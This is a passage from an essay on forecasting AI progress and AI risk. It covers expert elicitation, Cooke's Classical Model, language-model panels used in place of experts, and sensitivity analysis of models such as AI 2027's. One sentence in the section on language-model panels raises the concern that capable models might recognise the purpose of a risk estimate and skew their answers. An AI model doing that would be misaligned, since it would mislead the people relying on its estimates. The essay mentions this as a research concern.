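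The three-input model has only three pairs of inputs, but how they move together affects the forecast's range. Suppose, for illustration, that the inputs are lognormal, with 90% ranges of 2.5 to 10 months for D, 1.33 to 4 for U and about 7 to 58 for A. If the inputs are independent, the forecast has a 90% range of about 8 to 48 months. If they move together perfectly, so that a short doubling time always comes with a high current uplift and a low threshold, the range is about 3 to 74 months. The median is about 21 months in both cases, so a reader who sees only the median would miss the difference.

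Correlations can also narrow the range. A forecaster who measures uplift generously will set both U and A too high, so the ratio (A − 1)/(U − 1) may hardly change.

Asking experts for correlation coefficients is hard, but a modeller can avoid it. Each run of SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random and draws all the inputs from that person's distributions, so an optimist's U always goes with the same optimist's D and A. This preserves the correlation that comes from people's general attitudes without extra questions, but it does not capture the correlations that each expert believes exist between the inputs. For those, the modeller can ask conditional questions, such as "If U turned out to be 3, what would your range for D be?" SaferAI does something similar by asking for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded.

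### Scoring experts with Cooke's Classical Model

Experts can still give bad ranges when the procedure is good, so the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed with colleagues from the late 1980s, tests them. Experts answer the modeller's questions along with test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst scores the test answers and gives more weight to experts who score better.

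For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares that actually occur over M test questions s₁ to s₄. The gap between them is:

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds zero. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large through bad luck:

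Statistical accuracy = P(χ² ≥ 2M × I(s, p))

Here χ² is a random variable that follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for comparing observed with expected counts. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. As a rough guide, Colson and Cooke (2018) calculate that someone with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges has a 7% chance of missing three or more answers out of ten and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more.

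An expert could get good accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so the method also measures informativeness. The analyst takes the lowest and highest values that any expert gave for a question, including the truth if it lies outside them, and adds 10% of that span at each end. Let r₁ to r₄ be the fractions of this background range that the expert's four intervals cover. Then:

Information = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ/rₖ)

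The analyst averages this over all the questions. The score is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the background range, and it rises as the expert concentrates that probability. When answers span more than four orders of magnitude, the usual advice is to measure the background range on a logarithmic scale.

An expert's combined score is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their information score, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the whole panel's combined distribution the best score. Each expert's weight is their combined score divided by the sum of all the experts' combined scores.

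### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions about percentages, with a background range of 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert's answers have the same spread on every question. The cautious expert gives ranges like 30 to 70 and the confident expert gives ranges like 40 to 60, both with a median of 50.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
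| 2M × I(s, p) | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Combined score | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

For the cautious expert, the gap is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 0.89. The confident expert's answers carry twice as much information, but four of the ten truths lie outside their ranges. With two more misses, one on each side, the expert's statistical accuracy would fall to 0.002 and their weight to about half a percent. Narrow ranges cannot make up for frequent misses, because accuracy scores differ between experts far more than information scores do.

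The analyst then applies these weights to the experts' distributions for the input itself. If the cautious expert puts the chance that D is below 3 months at 10% and the confident expert puts it at 40%, the combined probability is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%.

Averaging the ends of the ranges is a mistake, although it is easier. If one expert's 90% range for D is 2 to 4 months and another's is 8 to 12, averaging the ends gives 5 to 8 months, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain D. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that combinations made this way failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

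Small differences between accuracy scores mean little. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in some intervals. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) describe two imaginary experts with identical 90% ranges. One scores 0.83, while the other, whose medians exactly match the true values on four questions, scores 0.39 because the formula counts an exact match as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good enough.

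### How well performance weights work

Most experts fail this test. In 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later expanded the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts, on subjects such as ice sheets and food poisoning. About three-quarters of those experts scored below 0.05, even though organisations had picked them for their expertise and the questions were about their own field.

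Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but this result is in-sample. The analysts used the same test questions to set the performance weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights.

For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and judged them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the expanded collection. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since statistical accuracy on the held-out questions averaged only 0.43 with performance weights, compared with 0.54 with equal weights.

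A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so judging by the second figure, pooling the experts' distributions with equal weights seems to remove most of their overconfidence. This simple method is useful for modellers with little time. One expert's narrow range matters less when other experts' ranges lie elsewhere.

Pooling whole distributions also improves the central value. Cooke and colleagues report a study in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, but the experts' medians averaged 533. The medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the median of an equally weighted pool and 1.65 times the error from the median of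 a performance-weighted pool.

Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, and earlier checks by others were less favourable. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40. Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises the weight that expert gets in predicting it.

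Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they randomly shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy would be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20 studies, so some experts are better than others at giving ranges, at least for the kind of question on the test.

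### Choosing test questions and paying for them

The most serious objection to the method is that performance weights help only if skill on the test questions carries over to the question that matters. Hanea and Nane point to studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They recommend test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. The best subject for a test question is a result in the same field that will come out shortly after the elicitation, and the last resort is a past result from a neighbouring field.

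The number of test questions is also a compromise. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the workshop lasts a full day. With few questions, the weights can be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues left out three questions at a time, eight of the 20 experts received some weight, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions were left out.

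Finding good questions takes time and knowledge of the subject. The ice sheet team spent more time agreeing on its questions than writing them. Cooke and colleagues consider it even harder to find analysts who can do the statistics and explain them to the people paying for the study. Hemming and colleagues tried the method on 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef and found that performance weights can help, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will.

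For a small AI model, weighting the experts equally is a reasonable default. Test questions may still be worth asking even if the modeller doesn't use them to calculate weights, since an expert who sees that six of their ten ranges missed the true value will probably give wider ranges next time.

### Elicitation in AI forecasting and AI risk models

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

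The participants also gave forecasts on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The medians were then close, at 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will reach that level, and much less about how that would affect the speed of AI progress.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the effects on society. The pilot included four extreme events, among them a doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. Their written reasons suggest that experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on that. The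 groups differed in this way even though the acceleration had been carefully defined in terms of effective compute. Averaging their forecasts would therefore mix answers to different questions.

METR describes these results as only suggestive. The sample was tiny, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so any average is fragile. The Forecasting Research Institute's full write-up also compares the forecasts with people's accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. These are weak test questions by the standards of the Classical Model, because Colson and Cooke (2018) advise against using general knowledge.

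SaferAI has gone further in building elicited numbers into a working model. Its December 2025 report covers nine types of cyberattack. For each type, the model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack to get an expected annual loss. The inputs depend on the hardest tasks AI can solve on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the inputs for a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and nine accepted. Each expert provided up to 50 estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, with ranges and reasons, over two rounds of the IDEA procedure. This takes weeks or months of part-time work, so the team used human experts for only one of its nine models.

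The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 100%. U, D and A are quantities with no upper limit, so a modeller should expect wide disagreement about them too.

SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so apparently only some experts adjust their ranges when they disagree with the group. This check only compares experts with each other, so it would miss an error shared by the whole group. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the model's exact numbers for now.

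### Language models as stand-in experts

For the other eight models, SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had it answer as each of them. On the ransomware model, where human answers were available, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, these differences compounded, and the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the AI's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

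Stranger still, the language model's ranges made expected losses fall in two of the nine scenarios when attackers had AI. SaferAI attributes this partly to the model's prediction that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of the distributions. The estimates for a world without AI had long upper tails, which raise the average. The language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where it predicted little change.

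Lorenz and Fritz tested AI panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked for the missing number. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, with an average error of about five percentage points. This is impressive, but filling a gap in a table of similar results is much easier than guessing A.

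The panels' ranges were worse than their central estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels had given "plausible" ranges rather than strict 90% ones, but a modeller who treated them as 90% ranges would be badly overconfident.

The expert personas also added little diversity. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of each other's answers, the difference between them shrank to 0.5 points. Using five personas on one model is closer to asking one expert five times than to asking a panel. A modeller who uses AI panels should include models from several companies and check how much they disagree before they see a summary of each other's answers.

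Jackson and colleagues raise the problem of circularity, because the systems that estimate the risk are built the same way as the systems that pose it. More capable models might also detect what an estimate is for and skew their answers. And policymakers may trust a number from an AI less than the same number from a human expert, even if the AI is as accurate.

AI panels already seem useful for rehearsing an elicitation. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a SaferAI study, their panels gave oddly low estimates of ransom payments. The information sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Finding such an ambiguity before nine experts have each given 50 answers would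 save a lot of work.

### Test questions for AI forecasters

AI is in some ways a good field for the Classical Model, because new measurements appear every few weeks. A modeller can ask experts about results that exist but are not yet public, or that will come out within a quarter. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes one way to do this. While the research group Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology, the institute collected predictions of the result from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

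For the three-input model, suitable questions might be:

| Input | Possible test questions | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| U, current coding uplift | Time saved in an uplift experiment that has finished but is unpublished; the speed-up between two named AI models on a fixed coding task | Close |
| D, doubling time | Growth in reported uplift between a company's last staff survey and its next; growth in time horizon over the next six months | Fairly close |
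| A, uplift at automation | In occupations that companies have since automated, how much faster the tools had made workers just before companies stopped employing them | Distant |

Experts should answer all these questions with a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, in the same units as the input, such as months or multiples. Yes-or-no questions like METR's need a different scoring formula and many more test questions.

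The formula for statistical accuracy treats ten test questions as ten independent trials, but answers to questions about AI tend to move together more than answers to questions about beef or ice sheets. If a strong new model comes out during the quarter, scores on every benchmark may jump, and a forecaster can miss all ten answers as a result. Another forecaster might get them all right just because they happened to be optimistic that quarter. Mixing in questions on chip production, revenue, staff numbers and electricity use would reduce this problem, as would spreading the questions over a year.

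No test question closely resembles A. The historical cases in the table are past results from a neighbouring field, which Hanea and Nane rank as a last resort. For A, a modeller should probably give every expert equal weight, whatever their scores on U and D, and pool their whole distributions so that the range stays as wide as their disagreement.

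## Measuring how much the forecast depends on each guess

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues) distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers often confuse. An uncertainty analysis, such as a Monte Carlo simulation, uses a range for every input to show how widely the forecast could vary, but it doesn't show which guesses cause the variation. A sensitivity analysis divides the forecast's uncertainty among the inputs, so the modeller can see which guesses need more work and which hardly matter.

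### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The three-input model gives 21 months when the current coding uplift U is 2, the doubling time D is 5 months, and the uplift A at which coding counts as automated is 20. These are the results of moving each input to a low and a high value:

| Input | Low value | Forecast in months | High value | Forecast in months | Difference |
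|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 8.5 | 8 | 34 | 25.5 |
| U | 1.2 | 33 | 4 | 13 | 19.5 |
| A | 10 | 16 | 100 | 33 | 17.3 |

Some of these values are based on evidence. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of 2 months before any adjustment. The limits for U come from METR's experiment with returning developers and from Anthropic's April 2026 survey. The upper limit for D and both limits for A are guesses.

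Modellers usually draw such results as a ranked bar chart, called a tornado plot. A vertical line marks the central forecast, and each input has a bar running from its earliest forecast to its latest, with the longest bar at the top. Both ends of each bar need labels showing the input values that produced them, because a high value of U makes the forecast earlier, while a high value of D or A makes it later.

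```
Months          0         10        20        30
D (2 to 8)               ============|=============
U (4 to 1.2)                 ========|============
A (10 to 100)                   =====|============
```

D comes first because it multiplies everything else in the formula, so doubling D doubles the forecast. A is inside a logarithm, so each doubling of (A − 1) adds only one doubling time, or 5 months. To double the forecast by changing A alone, a modeller would have to raise it from 20 to 362. The forecast's low sensitivity to A is somewhat reassuring, since A has the least evidence behind it.

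U is also inside the logarithm, but the formula first subtracts 1 from it, so small differences in U matter a lot when it is close to 1. Raising U from 2 to 3 makes the forecast 5 months earlier, and lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 makes it 5 months later. Whether AI speeds up engineers by 10% or 20% therefore matters as much for the date as whether it makes them two or three times as fast.

Some modellers measure only the slope at the central value, which is how much the forecast changes for a tiny change in the input. That would be misleading here because the slope varies. Another 0.1 of uplift shortens the forecast by about 0.7 months near U = 2, but by about 3 months near U = 1.2.

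### What this method misses

Changing one input at a time misses joint effects. Setting U to 1.2 adds about 12 months to the forecast, and setting D to 8 adds about 13. Making both changes gives a forecast of 53 months, compared with 46 if the separate effects are added together, because the longer doubling time also applies to the extra doublings that the lower uplift requires.

The errors get larger when all three inputs change. With every input at its slow value, the forecast is 72 months, although no single bar in the chart goes beyond 34. With every input at its fast value, the forecast is 3 months, whereas subtracting the three separate effects from 21 months would put the Automated Coder almost five months in the past.

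The method also leaves most combinations of inputs untried, which Saltelli and colleagues explain with geometry. If a model has three inputs that can each vary between two limits, the possible combinations fill a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie in or on the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which has about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the equivalent cube. With 33, the number in the AI Futures Model, it fills far less than a trillionth of one percent.

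Changing one input at a time never tests the combinations that occur in nearly every run of a Monte Carlo simulation. When a computer draws 33 inputs at random, several of them will almost certainly be far from their central values at once.

If a model only adds its inputs together, each with a fixed weight, changing one input at a time correctly measures that input's effect, whatever the values of the others. The results are also easy to explain, because any change in the forecast must come from the input that was changed. This method is a sensible first step for a small model, but a modeller should at least also run the forecast with every input set to its fast value, and again with every input set to its slow value.

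### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs together. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a standard measure of spread. The method, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed, asks how much of the forecast's variance would disappear if the modeller knew one input exactly. For a forecast y and an input xᵢ, the first-order Sobol index is:

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

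V(y) is the variance of the forecast when every input varies. E(y | xᵢ) is the average forecast when xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as xᵢ changes, the index is high. An index of 0.7 means learning the input's true value would remove 70% of the variance on average.

The three-input model is simple enough to calculate by hand. Write L for the number of doublings still needed, log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)), so that the forecast is D × L. Assume that D and L are independent. Let c be the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the mean, which measures spread relative to size. The calculation has three steps:

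1. The variance of a product of two independent inputs is the square of the mean forecast multiplied by (c_D² + c_L² + c_D²c_L²).
2. For a given D, the average forecast is D times the mean of L. Its variance is the square of the mean forecast multiplied by c_D².
3. Dividing the second result by the first gives D's share: c_D² / (c_D² + c_L² + c_D²c_L²).

L's share has c_L² as its numerator instead, and the joint effect's share has c_D²c_L². With c_D = 0.5 and c_L = 0.3, the three numerators are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0225. D accounts for 69% of the variance, L for 25%, and their joint effect for 6%.

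These numbers are shares of the variance, not of the error in months. Learning the true value of D would remove 69% of the variance on average and leave 31%, which is L's share plus the joint effect. The typical error in months is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 44%.

The same method can split L into its two inputs. The discussion of correlated inputs uses illustrative 90% ranges of 2.5 to 10 months for D, 1.33 to 4 for U and about 7 to 58 for A. With those ranges, D accounts for about 61% of the variance, U and A for about 16% each, and joint effects for 6%.

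Larger models have no such formula, but a modeller who has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can estimate the indices from its results:

1. Sort the runs by the value of one input.
2. Cut the sorted list into about 20 groups of equal size.
3. Calculate the average forecast in each group.
4. Divide the variance of those averages by the variance of all the forecasts.

This method needs a few thousand runs to keep chance differences between the groups small. Plotting the forecast against each input is quicker, and the plots are often good enough to rank the inputs.

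An input with a low first-order index can still affect the forecast. Suppose a forecast contains the product of two inputs that each average zero. Learning one of them leaves the average forecast unchanged, so both first-order indices are zero, yet the inputs cause all of the product's variance. Before fixing an input at a single value, a modeller should check its total index, which is the first-order index plus every joint effect that involves the input. In the example with D and L, the total indices are 75% for D and 31% for L, which add up to more than 100% because both include the joint effect.

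The shares also hold only if the inputs are independent. If U, D and A moved together perfectly, learning one would reveal the other two, and each would have a first-order index of 100%.

### How often published analyses fall short

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed how researchers do sensitivity analysis. They searched for articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas. Removing duplicates and unsuitable papers left 280. By their count, 42% of these failed the basic requirement of properly exploring the space of possible inputs.

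Of the 280 papers reviewed, 41% varied inputs together in their sensitivity analysis, 34% varied them one at a time, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Varying one input at a time is adequate when the model is linear, but the reviewers could confirm this in only about 7% of papers. At least 61% used nonlinear models. Twenty-four papers contained only an uncertainty analysis.

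In medicine and economics, the reviewers often found papers with both a full Monte Carlo simulation and a one-at-a-time tornado plot. The researchers already had the runs they needed to rank the inputs better. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that the researchers didn't know this, or copied the method from influential papers in their field.

The sample consists of highly cited papers, which the reviewers expected to be at least as good as the average in their fields. It isn't direct evidence about AI forecasting, and practice may have improved since 2017. The reviewers also advocate the methods that score well on their criteria, though this doesn't affect whether the geometric argument is valid.

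They mention that moving many inputs at once also helps find mistakes in the code, because it often makes a model crash or give absurd results. In the three-input model, for example, drawing U and A together will occasionally produce a current uplift above the threshold, and so a forecast date in the past.

### The ranges are guesses too

Every result so far depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. METR's experiment also produced a lower figure for U, 1.04x. If the modeller uses that instead of 1.2x as the low end of U's range, the forecast at that end rises from 33 months to 44. U's bar then becomes longer than D's, so the ranking changes even though the model is the same.

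Variance shares are just as easy to change. If c_L is 0.6 instead of 0.3, D's share falls from 69% to 36% and L's rises from 25% to 51%. An overconfident modeller who gives the least understood input a narrow range will therefore make that input look unimportant.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, includes an estimate of when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The best AI then scored about 0.6, and Lifland and Jurkovic considered 1.5 roughly the level of the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which required them to set a ceiling. Nobody knew how high scores could go, so they drew the ceiling from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They reported that the choice of ceiling made little difference, because changing it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half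 a year.

The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, replied that this was bound to happen because both ends of the tested range, 1.75 and 2.25, are well above the best human performance. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the target. That result would have mattered more than any change in the date, but the test didn't include ceilings that low.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly the effect grows. It starts at a score of 0.6 and keeps the curve's growth rate fixed, whereas a real fit would adjust the rate as well:

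| Ceiling | Time to reach 1.5, compared with a ceiling of 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 12% shorter |
| 1.75 | 26% longer |
| 1.67 | 42% longer |
| 1.55 | About twice as long |
| 1.5 or lower | Never |

Lifland and Jurkovic calculated the 1.67 in the table by averaging the ceilings that the benchmark's creators had estimated for individual tasks. It is below the range that Lifland and Jurkovic tested, but their own normal distribution gives about a 2% chance that the ceiling is 1.5 or lower.

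The forecasters expected a higher ceiling because they had chosen 1.5 as a target that AI could reach. But that belief needs separate evidence, because the sensitivity test assumed it. In December 2025 they added "within this range" to their claim, which makes it accurate.

titotal found a further problem. The simulation never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster had entered a date for reaching 1.5 by judgement, and Lifland said that the curve had informed those dates. A test of the ceiling could therefore reveal little about the final forecast. In their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted that there were issues with how they had joined the RE-Bench part to the rest.

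An input without a range gets a share of zero, however important it is. For example, the original simulation started every run from a time horizon of 15 minutes, and in the runs where growth sped up, each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the one before. titotal considered the 10% one of the most influential numbers in the model, and Lifland later gave it a range.

Ranges can also be wrong because the modeller has seen the results. Saltelli and colleagues describe the temptation to "massage" the uncertainty in the inputs until the output looks acceptable, since honest ranges may lead to an embarrassingly wide forecast. The AI Futures Project raised a milder version of this worry about its August 2026 forecasts. Its forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values. Writing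 down all the ranges before the first run takes little effort and helps guard against this. The modeller should also define every range in the same way, for example as a 90% range, because the ranking is meaningless if one input has a cautious range and another has a narrow one.

Another approach needs no ranges at all. The modeller picks a result that would matter and calculates how far each input would have to move to produce it. For the three-input model to put the Automated Coder in January 2030, 41 months after August 2026, one of these would have to be true:

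- D is 9.7 months instead of 5
- U is 1.06 instead of 2
- A is 295 instead of 20

Readers can then judge whether such values are believable. The value for U is close to the lowest estimate from METR's experiment, which METR itself thought was too low.

### When learning an input would change a decision

An input can have a large effect on a forecast without mattering to the person who uses the forecast. Its importance to that person is measured by the value of information, which is how much better their decision would be, on average, if they learned the input's true value before deciding. This is zero if they would make the same decision whatever they learned.

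The forecasters' response to titotal uses the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive while they are studying might still decide to go. For that person, an input is worth investigating if it could raise the 10% substantially, but not if it would only move the median arrival date from 2045 to 2055.

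A small example shows how to calculate the value. Suppose a research team can choose between two projects. The large one takes 12 months and is worth 100 points, but only if the team finishes before an Automated Coder arrives. The small one is worth 60 points whatever happens. The team keeps U and A at their central values and gives D a 25% chance of being 2 months, a 50% chance of being 5 and a 25% chance of being 8. These three values of D give forecasts of 8.5, 21 and 34 months.

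Without further information, the large project is worth 75 points on average, so the team chooses it. If the team could learn D first, it would switch to the small project whenever D was 2 months. Its average result would be 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 100, or 90 points. Learning D is therefore worth up to 15 points.

If D stays at 5, learning the true value of U or A would be worth nothing, because changing U between 1.2 and 4, or A between 10 and 100, never brings the forecast below 12 months. In a full calculation all three inputs would vary, and learning U or A would be worth something, because a low A could change the decision when D is also short.

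If the large project took 30 months, a high D, a low U or a high A could each make it worthwhile, so all three would be worth investigating. If it took five years, changing any one input within these ranges would not change the decision.

The 15 points are an upper limit, because real studies give imperfect answers. The study also has to be feasible. An AI company could improve the estimate of D by asking the same employees the same question twice, several months apart. Nobody can measure A before the milestone, so even if it had the highest value of information, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

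### What AI forecasters publish

Developers of AI forecasting models differ in how much of this work they do themselves and how much they leave to users.

METR published a sensitivity analysis for its eight-input model. It varies one input across its range while drawing the other seven at random, and plots the median year in which AI has automated 99% of AI R&D. This is better than holding the other seven at their central values, because each plotted median reflects many combinations of those inputs.

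The forecast depended most on two inputs, how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and how much AI has to improve for the automated share of the work to rise from 50% to 73%. METR's range for the second input is about a 4.5-fold to a 67-fold improvement, and it delays the median to 2036 only if it is above 37-fold. A high value for the first input, 0.9 on a range from 0.3 to 1, still gives 2034. METR concludes that both inputs would have to be high for a date after 2036.

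The relative importance of labour and computing power in research had little effect on the forecast, which METR attributes to how fast both grow in the model. Much depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. For the speed of automation, one of the two inputs that matter most, a colleague preferred a range that started at about 8-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

The AI Futures Model's developers have published a sensitivity analysis that they call basic. The five main sliders on the model's website control the most influential inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of the December 2025 version, says that only some of the input values rest on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses", which readers can change.

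One input in that version controlled whether each doubling of the time horizon was easier than the last. According to METR, changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The later date assumes that the doublings do not get easier. One of the developers made the same assumption with different values for the other inputs and got 2035. The 14-year difference shows why a result from changing one input at a time needs to be reported with the values of the others.

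This sensitivity was one reason the group switched to coding uplift. The change makes the forecast depend less on one disputed guess but makes another harder to test. A is an output of the full model, so it has no bar in a chart of that model's inputs.

Epoch AI has built several models that users can adjust. One of them, *GATE* (2025), models how AI automation affects the economy. The paper's appendices give plausible ranges for the inputs and reasons for the preset values. Users can change inputs such as the returns to research spending and the requirements for full automation, and can switch parts of the model on and off, such as investors' uncertainty about AI progress.

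Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and that they become unreliable for some input values because the model's search for the best path of investment can fail. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. This is worth doing with any complicated model, because a large jump after a small change may be a numerical error rather than real sensitivity.

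Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents an older model, the Full Takeoff Model. It summarises 10,000 Monte Carlo runs and includes a ranking of the inputs, which Epoch AI calls "superficial". More usefully, it repeats the whole simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the amount of computation needed to automate all productive tasks. This tests the guessed range itself, which few analyses do.

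Outsiders can run such tests too. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* examines Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates when AI will be able to transform society. Epoch AI combines an estimate of the computation required with projections of algorithms, investment and hardware. To estimate the computation, Epoch AI assumes that AI can do science once its scientific writing is indistinguishable from a human's over a long enough text.

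Two inputs in that estimate are largely guesses. One is the length of text over which the AI has to pass as human. The other is a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge to spot the AI. A higher slowdown factor makes the forecast earlier, because a judge who is easier to fool sets a lower standard. The original median was 2033. Convergence Analysis changed the guesses one at a time:

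| Change | New median |
|---|---|
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Required text ten times as long | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis found none of these values wildly implausible. A perfect judge's standard is the required length divided by the slowdown factor, so the two inputs work as a ratio. Using the middle of each range, the three changes raise that standard by roughly 2.4, 10 and 17 times, so they are different sizes of the same change.

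Changes in the other direction had much less effect, and the earliest median was 2025. The median had little room to become earlier because the model, by default, rules out any requirement that the largest training run so far had already met. The small effect therefore does not mean that the guesses matter less in that direction. A modeller who sees a lopsided bar should check whether a built-in limit is responsible.

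Convergence Analysis also tested an input that came from data. Epoch AI had found errors in a published formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size and training data. Replacing the formula in a separate version of the Direct Approach with different settings moved the median from 2054 to 2044. Newer data on computing power and algorithms similarly moved the Full Takeoff Model's AGI forecast from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. A sensitivity analysis should therefore include the measured and fitted inputs as well as the guessed ones.

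## Testing a guessed curve: the AI 2027 timelines model

A sensitivity analysis usually varies a model's inputs but not its equations. But modellers also choose the equations by judgement, and that choice can change the forecast more than any single number. One example is the model that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*. Its simpler version extends the trend in AI's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. That makes it a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.

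The forecasters didn't know whether the time horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, so they gave weights to three curves:

| Curve | Time each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The same as the last | 45% | 50% |
| Faster than exponential | 10% less than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Slower than exponential | 10% more than the last | 10% | 10% |

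### How the faster curve reaches infinity

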